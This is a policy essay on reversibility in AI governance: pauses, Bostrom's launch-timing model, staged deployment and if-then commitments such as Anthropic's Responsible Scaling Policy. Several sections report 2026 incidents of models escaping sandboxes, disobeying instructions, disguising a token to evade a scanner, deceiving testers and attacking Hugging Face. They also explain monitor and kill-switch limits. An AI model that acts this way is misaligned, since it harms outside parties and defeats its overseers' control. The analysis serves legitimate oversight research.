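How far a developer can reverse a decision depends mainly on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it.

A company that offers access to a model through its own servers keeps the weights, so it can withdraw the model, block a user or add a safeguard within hours. It cannot undo harm already done, such as a theft committed with the model's help. A reversibility requirement would allow this kind of access, which also makes staged deployment possible. It would forbid arrangements that make withdrawal impossible in practice, such as letting a power grid depend on a model without a backup. Such dependence can build up gradually.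 A hospital can easily stop using a model in the first month, but not after it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Once other people have downloaded them, the developer can delete only its own copy, and users can remove many of the model's safeguards with further training. A company that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, so the choice has the same structure as the wilderness example. A reversibility requirement would forbid publication, or allow it only with strong evidence that nobody could do grave harm with the model. This restriction has a drawback, because published weights let outside researchers examine a model closely and let users run it without depending on the company. The case for it is also weaker if the weights of an equally capable model are already public, because withholding these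 weights would then do little to keep access to that capability restricted.

Stolen weights also cannot be recalled, and the company may not know about the theft. A rule about publication does not help because nobody decided to publish. The company's last relevant decision was to train the model, or to store it on computers that a thief could break into. To prevent irreversible theft, the requirement would have to forbid training or storing a sufficiently dangerous model until the company can protect it against the people likely to want it.

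An AI system is beyond human control if people can neither shut it down nor correct it, for example because it has copied itself to computers they cannot find. This is the hardest case to reverse, since people lose the means of reversing anything else the system does. A ban on public release would come too late, because a system could escape from the developer's network during training or testing. The requirement would have to forbid developers from running such a system at all unless they had good reason to believe they could stop it.

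Events in 2026 made this less hypothetical. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Successive groups arose and were wiped out over the summer, so the agents were not fully beyond human control. But nobody had to decide to release them for this to happen.

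### Whether a pause can be undone

The OECD points out that both the damage a policy prevents and the costs it imposes can be irreversible. A fishing boat, for instance, has few other uses if its owner has to stop fishing. If a halt to AI development were permanent in practice, option value would count against halting too.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI development would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will still want it later. Grace also objects that refusing to stop for this reason means trusting the judgment of people today far more than that of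 people in the future.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, also posted on LessWrong by the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026), argues that wanting to restart AI development after a pause would not be enough. In its view, AI progress depends only on Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and rising investment, which in turn depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the markets. Investors who left during a pause would be hard to bring back, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

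This is a good argument that restarting would be slow, but a weaker one that it would never happen. The AI winters that began in the 1970s and late 1980s both ended. By wolajacy's own account, chips would also keep improving. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a hundredfold fall in spending would set developers back about 13 years, since making up a factor of 100 takes between six and seven halvings. Chips might improve more slowly without demand from AI companies, which would lengthen the delay.

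Grace's argument also has a gap, because people may want to restart and still be unable to agree to do so. How likely this is depends on who stops and how. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers three kinds of pause. If a leading company pauses alone, the delay ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, particularly if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatised the technology. A well-enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

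Some advocates want a pause that is hard to end. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, during which people would either work on problems such as alignment or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that a company could easily undo. The company would stop frontier training but move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and it would resume training if others did not follow its example. Keeping the staff answers part of wolajacy's worry, but not the part about investors.

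To see how much permanence matters in the worked example, let r be the probability that the company never restarts after waiting. With a loss of 1,000 and a test that catches half of bad systems, waiting is worth 76(1 − r), which is more than the 35 from building now unless r exceeds 54 percent. If the test catches only one bad system in five, the limit on r falls to 24 percent. With a loss of 2,000, never building is better than building without the test, so even a certainty of never restarting would be no reason to build now. wolajacy's case therefore depends on both the prediction of a winter and the judgment that building now is better than never building.

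### Bostrom's timing model

Even if a pause ends on time, the deaths during it cannot be reversed. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence he gives them 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching, and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens expected life if

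(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. It is also a break-even point for a choice between now and never, and Bostrom does not recommend launching at that level of risk if waiting would reduce it.

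His next model allows for waiting, during which safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. These are some of the optimal waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different levels of initial risk.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
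| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The calculation behind the table is fairly simple. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and k the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Expected life is longest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

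(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k),

or immediately if it is already lower. When safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 percent. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and a launch would have had roughly a four in five chance of saving them, so the gain and the loss are equal. In other words, the best policy for existing people in this model is to accept almost a one in five chance that everyone dies.

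Other assumptions affect the best wait much more when safety work is slow than when it is fast. If the risk starts at 80 percent and halves each year, the best wait is 4.6 years. It stays between 3.9 and 4.6 years when Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent, makes life after the launch twice as good and allows for people valuing additional years less as their lives get longer. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the same changes move the best wait from 14 years to 76, then to 27 and finally to 32.

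Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. This is Hanemann's point about learning that depends on development. In Bostrom's main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives and 25 percent a year for the next year. Together, these declines cut the risk almost in half, after which progress slows sharply.

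The best pause often ends when one of these fast periods ends. If AGI would normally take five years and safety work cut the risk by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives would be about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If people could also speed up development, the best plan in both cases would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than derives from data.

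He also adds tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times in five. Decision makers then launch or wait depending on the results, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent. As in the work by Gollier and colleagues, better information does not always lead to more caution. The model does not include the possibility that a dangerous system passes because it behaves well only during tests.

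Leaving out future generations has an even larger effect. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, very long delays can in theory be best when they reduce existential risk. In a variation on his formula, suppose the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 percent yearly chance that something else causes human extinction, and safety work cuts an initial AI risk of 50 percent by 10 percent a year. The best time to launch is then after about 38 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 percent, compared with 9.4 years and a 19 percent risk under Bostrom's assumptions.

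In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would cite the paper in favour of acceleration even though its calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view that only existing people matter, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

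Moving fast now and pausing later also faces a practical objection. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* questions the common assumption that people have limited "pausing credit", which they should save until the most advanced AI is available to help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that a pause would be difficult to arrange now but harder once AI reaches human level. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. His timing model assumes that whoever reaches AGI will be able to stop there, so if Dickens is right, moving quickly towards AGI could remove the chance to pause that makes the plan attractive.

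## Staged deployment

Staged deployment applies the option-value argument for small, reversible steps to model releases. Most people have to wait for the model, as they would during a pause, but meanwhile a smaller group uses it and finds its faults.

### From drug trials to GPT-2

Drug companies have tested new medicines in stages for decades. They usually give a new medicine first to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose, then to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and then to a few thousand to weigh its benefits against its side effects. If 3 of the first 40 volunteers develop liver damage, the company stops after harming 3 people instead of thousands.

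In 2010, the policy researchers Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes of "planned adaptation", in which the regulator commits in advance to revising its rules and arranges to produce the knowledge it will need to do so. They found few. One was the federal limit on fine particles in the air, which the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review every five years, while the government pays for research on the health effects. Staged deployment also needs both the commitment to revise and the means of learning, because a stage from which the developer learns nothing only delays release.

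OpenAI introduced staged release for language models in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built the model in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

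OpenAI used the time to study the risks. It gave the model to four universities and institutes, including Cornell, which studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute, which studied how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where its staff found some discussion of misuse, mostly prompted by press coverage of the launch, but hardly any explicit plans and little sign that anyone had the skill to carry them out. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe.

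The GPT-2 release differed from staged deployment in that OpenAI published the weights at every step, so it could decline to take the next step but could not undo earlier ones. It also could not control the schedule. One group of students published a similar model before OpenAI had released its largest, partly to show that this was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI withheld the model. The nine months passed without visible harm, but GPT-2 may have been too weak to cause much, in which case an immediate release would also have gone well.

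### The stages

Companies now offer most frontier models through their own servers, which gives them much finer control over access. A model can pass through six stages: training, internal testing, staff use, use by selected outsiders, general access, and publication of the weights.

During training, the developer learns how quickly the model's abilities are growing and may notice bad behavior, such as cheating on tasks. Much of this is learned during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Because many of these tasks involve running code, the model acts on real computers long before it has any users. Only the developer is at risk while the model stays within its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, but an escape would also put anyone with a computer on the internet at risk. The developer can stop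 the run and delete the weights without taking anything away from customers.

Internal testing measures what the model can do, including dangerous things. To find out how well a model can hack, testers may remove safeguards that always stay on for customers. The model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than after release, even though far fewer people have access to it. The developer can cancel a test at any time.

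Staff use shows how the model behaves in real work, which is longer and messier than a test. It also gives the model more to damage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that a model at this stage at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. The company can cut off access quickly, but by then it may have built code the model wrote into other systems. Some proposals add a waiting period before staff may use a new model for AI research.

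Selected outside users try things that no employee thought of, and some bring expertise that the company lacks. The company can end their access but cannot take back what they have already obtained from the model. The company usually chooses these testers, who may worry about losing early access if they report unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers.

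General access exposes everyone to the model's risks. It also reveals rare failures and inventive misuse that appear only with a very large number of users. The company can still withdraw the model, but doing so becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on it.

Once the weights are public, outside researchers can learn more about the model than at any earlier stage, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. A company can also reach this stage unintentionally. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

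### What staging assumes

Staged deployment assumes that people can survive a failure at one stage and that a model's behaviour at that stage predicts its behaviour at the next.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000. If the company releases it to everyone at once and users hold 100 million conversations a day, about 10,000 conversations a day will include dangerous advice. If the company starts with a trial of 50,000 conversations, about five will include it, and there is a more than 99 percent chance of at least one. If somebody notices, the company can correct the fault before the full release.

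Now suppose the model copies itself to computers nobody can find. The trial is just as likely to reveal this failure, but a single occurrence may be a disaster. Keeping the trial small limits the number of failures, which helps only if each failure is bearable.

The assumption about prediction matters most when a trial goes well. If 50,000 conversations produce no dangerous advice, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 50,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 6,000 failures a day. If the company instead expands to 500,000 conversations, it can expect at most about 30 failures before the next review, which is the statistical reason to prefer several small steps to one large one.

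The calculation assumes that later conversations will be similar to earlier ones. They may not be, because new users make new requests and a model with more access has more ways to fail. Some models also behave differently when tested, a problem that drug trials do not have.

### Holding back Mythos

Staging worked fairly well in 2026 when the main danger was misuse by customers. Anthropic's Mythos models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company initially considered them too dangerous for the public. In April it gave the first of them to a limited group, the members of its Project Glasswing, which includes cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

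In late May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made "swift progress" on the safeguards needed for a general release. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe for general use. The rule did constrain the company, which had for about two months held back a product that it could presumably have sold widely.

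The partners' experience was probably good evidence of what the models could do, but poor evidence of how the public would use them, because Anthropic had chosen partners who were unlikely to attack anyone. The decision to open access in June therefore had to rest mainly on the new safeguards. If these proved too weak, Anthropic could still ban users or withdraw the model. The announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that withdrawal is practical, because Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time and Anthropic then restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

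### When testing and use disagree

Other cases in 2026 concerned what the models did on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed.

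In one case, researchers asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when it ran the code. A filter that checks one action at a time can easily miss this, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

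OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is how staging is supposed to work, but only one of its two assumptions held. The tests had not predicted how the model would behave in use, but OpenAI could recover because the failures were mild and few people had access. The recovery was incomplete. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other benchmark participants had already seen the model's method, and several later records built on it. That did no harm, but it would have if the model had published something dangerous.

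OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

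OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the clearest examples of a middle rule that binds. The decision was probably expensive, since people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The board's safety committee had previously made two formal requests to delay models, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, cited by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

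Bad test results are more reliable here than good ones. A model that deceives its testers will probably deceive customers too, but one that passes may still do what OpenAI's long-running model did. Shelving a model protects only the people who would have used it. Unless OpenAI deletes GPT-6.1 Astra, the model can still cause trouble inside the company, as Jain acknowledged when she said that development has to be safe both inside the company and after release.

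### Harm before any release

The most serious incident of the year took place during internal testing in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

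According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models attacked Hugging Face without being told to target it, while running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their cyber abilities. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no decision about release could have prevented the attack. This stage was supposed to expose only OpenAI to risk, but the agents harmed a company that had no part in the test.

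Hugging Face survived the attack, and OpenAI learned a great deal from it. But staged deployment depends on the next failure being survivable too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

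The next escape occurred during training on September 20, when an agent practising search tasks found a gap in the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it 3 minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said its teams should pause a run if they could not dismiss a warning of a serious breach within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

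The questions to the chatbot did little damage, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, staff use, and release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

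| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In the company's everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Anywhere customers want | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

Research now takes place offline, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the work automatically. In other cases, staff can order a halt, and a central system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. This cutoff would have saved time in September if the kill switch caused the delay, but it does not help people decide sooner to order a halt.

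As the table shows, OpenAI relies on isolation during research because, by its own account, nobody can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for everyday work, most of that isolation is gone and alignment becomes one of the main protections. The review before staff use therefore has to establish something about the model's alignment, even though the July and September cases happened at a company that was already testing for alignment.

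### What staging can control

Staged deployment works well against misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose the first users, learn how people abuse the model and exclude those who do. Staging also works for ordinary defects if they are common enough to appear in a small trial and mild enough for its participants to tolerate. It works less well for rare defects that cause immense harm.

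Staged deployment offers much less protection against dangers during training and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this argument over a year before the Hugging Face attack. It pointed out that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves while the company is training it or using it internally. Governments require strong security for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology before anyone deploys them, and METR argued that they should treat powerful AI the same way. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the public may be at risk from a model without knowing that it exists.

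Company rules have only partly reflected this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, but it requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, about a month after the start of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

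One remedy is to add a review before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

That difficulty is greatest before training, because the finished model does not exist yet and the developer has to judge it from smaller or older models. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and again in August, when it ran smaller-scale training while keeping its largest run on hold. But its long-running model broke out of the sandbox because it kept trying where earlier models had stopped, so studying those models would not have revealed the danger. Restricting access to a few employees did not make the sandbox stronger.

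## If-then commitments

With an if-then commitment, a company announces the standard for a review between stages before it has a model that might fail. The review is of little use if the company chooses the standard just before a launch, when it has the strongest reasons to choose an easy one.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could later enforce them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by mid-2024. Anthropic's came first, and its revisions show what happens to a commitment as models get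 closer to the capability that triggers it.

### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has a trigger capability, a test that shows whether a model has it, a safeguard, and a fallback in case the safeguard is not ready. Many commitments also have an escape clause, which releases the company from its promise in stated circumstances.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six triggers, which he calls tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the other two are cheap mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He looked for capabilities that might lead to a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or that had a substantial chance of causing one above $10 billion. He also wanted the safeguards to be difficult to build, because a company that can easily remove a risk should do so at once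 instead of making a conditional promise. He left out dangers that people could adapt to after the first incidents. If criminals began using AI for fraud on a large scale, banks would probably improve their fraud detection before the losses became catastrophic.

His fullest example is a model that can take the place of an expert adviser on weapons.

| Part | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
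| Trigger | The model can give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon |
| Test | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help, or the model takes easier tests that it would have to pass first |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
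| Fallback | The company neither deploys nor stores the model until it has both safeguards |
| Escape clause | The company may stop complying if a developer that does not comply is close to building more capable models |

Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, and suggests that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

Suppose a company's model does badly on written questions about laboratory work. The model is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. The next model answers the questions as well as a specialist. The questions can no longer rule out that the model might be able to guide a novice through months of practical work, so the company has to run an expensive trial with novices or assume the worst. If the novices succeed and outside testers can still bypass the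 model's refusals, the company has to hold the model back. It probably has to pause further training too, because the commitment forbids even storing such a model without adequate security. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer and acting when tests show that the capability is near.

People who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional rule. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within five years and another thinks there is a 5 percent chance. If it arrives, it will do 500 units of harm unless safeguards costing 100 are in place, and testing for it costs 2. The second person would reject a rule that required the safeguards immediately, since it would cost 100 to avoid an expected loss of 25. A rule that required safeguards only if testing found the capability would have an expected cost of 2 + 0.05 × 100 =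 7 for the second person and 2 + 0.80 × 100 = 82 for the first. Both should accept it, since each figure is lower than the cost of immediate safeguards and the expected loss from having none.

That agreement may not last once the capability arrives. The second person, who expected to pay 7, must now pay 100, and the company may by then have a valuable product to protect. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards will be ready in time. If they take three years to build and the tests give six months' warning, the company must either start early, which removes much of the saving, or wait two and a half years.

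Karnofsky acknowledged other limits. Nobody can fully rule out that a model has a given capability, and the risks that turn out to matter may be ones nobody anticipated. If-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. He also did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw these commitments as prototypes for regulation, which he thought might be possible within about two years.

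### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies together made a promise of this kind to the British and South Korean governments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

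In the text, which Karnofsky reproduces in his Carnegie Endowment paper, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" "in the extreme" case where they cannot apply mitigations that keep risks below the thresholds. That sentence makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue development or deployment.

The rest of the text gives the companies much more discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is below them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. A company can therefore raise a threshold it finds inconvenient and still comply with the text. How much the Seoul fallback constrains the companies depends on the policies they wrote for themselves.

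### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. More capable models had to meet higher levels, with stricter security and stronger protection against misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

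Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 after reviewing the policy's first year. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

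The new version accordingly allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. It also replaced a fixed list of tests with an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help had originally required stricter safeguards, but would now only prompt further evaluation. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify the ASL-3 standard.

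Despite these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. That version took effect on May 14, 2025, with one small change, which was that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions) was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic changed the standard about a week before having to meet it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the reason was risk or convenience.

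Some people had long doubted that the policy would stop Anthropic. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one critic called the policy's presentation misleading in practice, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the critic did not expect Anthropic to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards.

### Version 3.0

The critic's doubts proved justified in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. A table lists the two side by side for each capability threshold.

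The two columns can differ greatly. If a model could help a well-supported team create weapons capable of causing a catastrophe worse than any in the past, the industry recommendation is for its developer to make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to succeed. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It hopes to promote the recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

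Anthropic replaced the old fallback with a promise of more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks, it has to publish an analysis of the competition and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees.

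A promise to delay remains in an appendix on competitors, but only in two situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it is at least as safe as they are |
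| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which two or three companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, and the appendix does not require it to delay. If every leading company adopted the same appendix while none had strong safeguards, none would have to delay, since each could cite the others' lack of strong safeguards.

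The standard of evidence also favours going ahead. Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before the promise to delay applies. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it will then use its best judgment. Uncertainty about competitors can therefore be a reason to postpone precautions under Anthropic's appendix, whereas the Rio Declaration does not accept uncertainty as a reason to postpone them.

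### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether a lone pause would make things worse depends on how competitors respond.

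Defenders of the change also argued that if a company must stop or pay for very expensive safeguards once it declares that a model has reached a threshold, its staff are under pressure to find that the model has not reached it. Anthropic's record makes this plausible. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgments than it would have liked. Under the old policy, the opposite finding would have required it to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models.

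Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected it to upset people who thought the company had made commitments it could not undo. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, he added that his earlier writing had relied on government policy, not voluntary restraint, to make if-then commitments effective.

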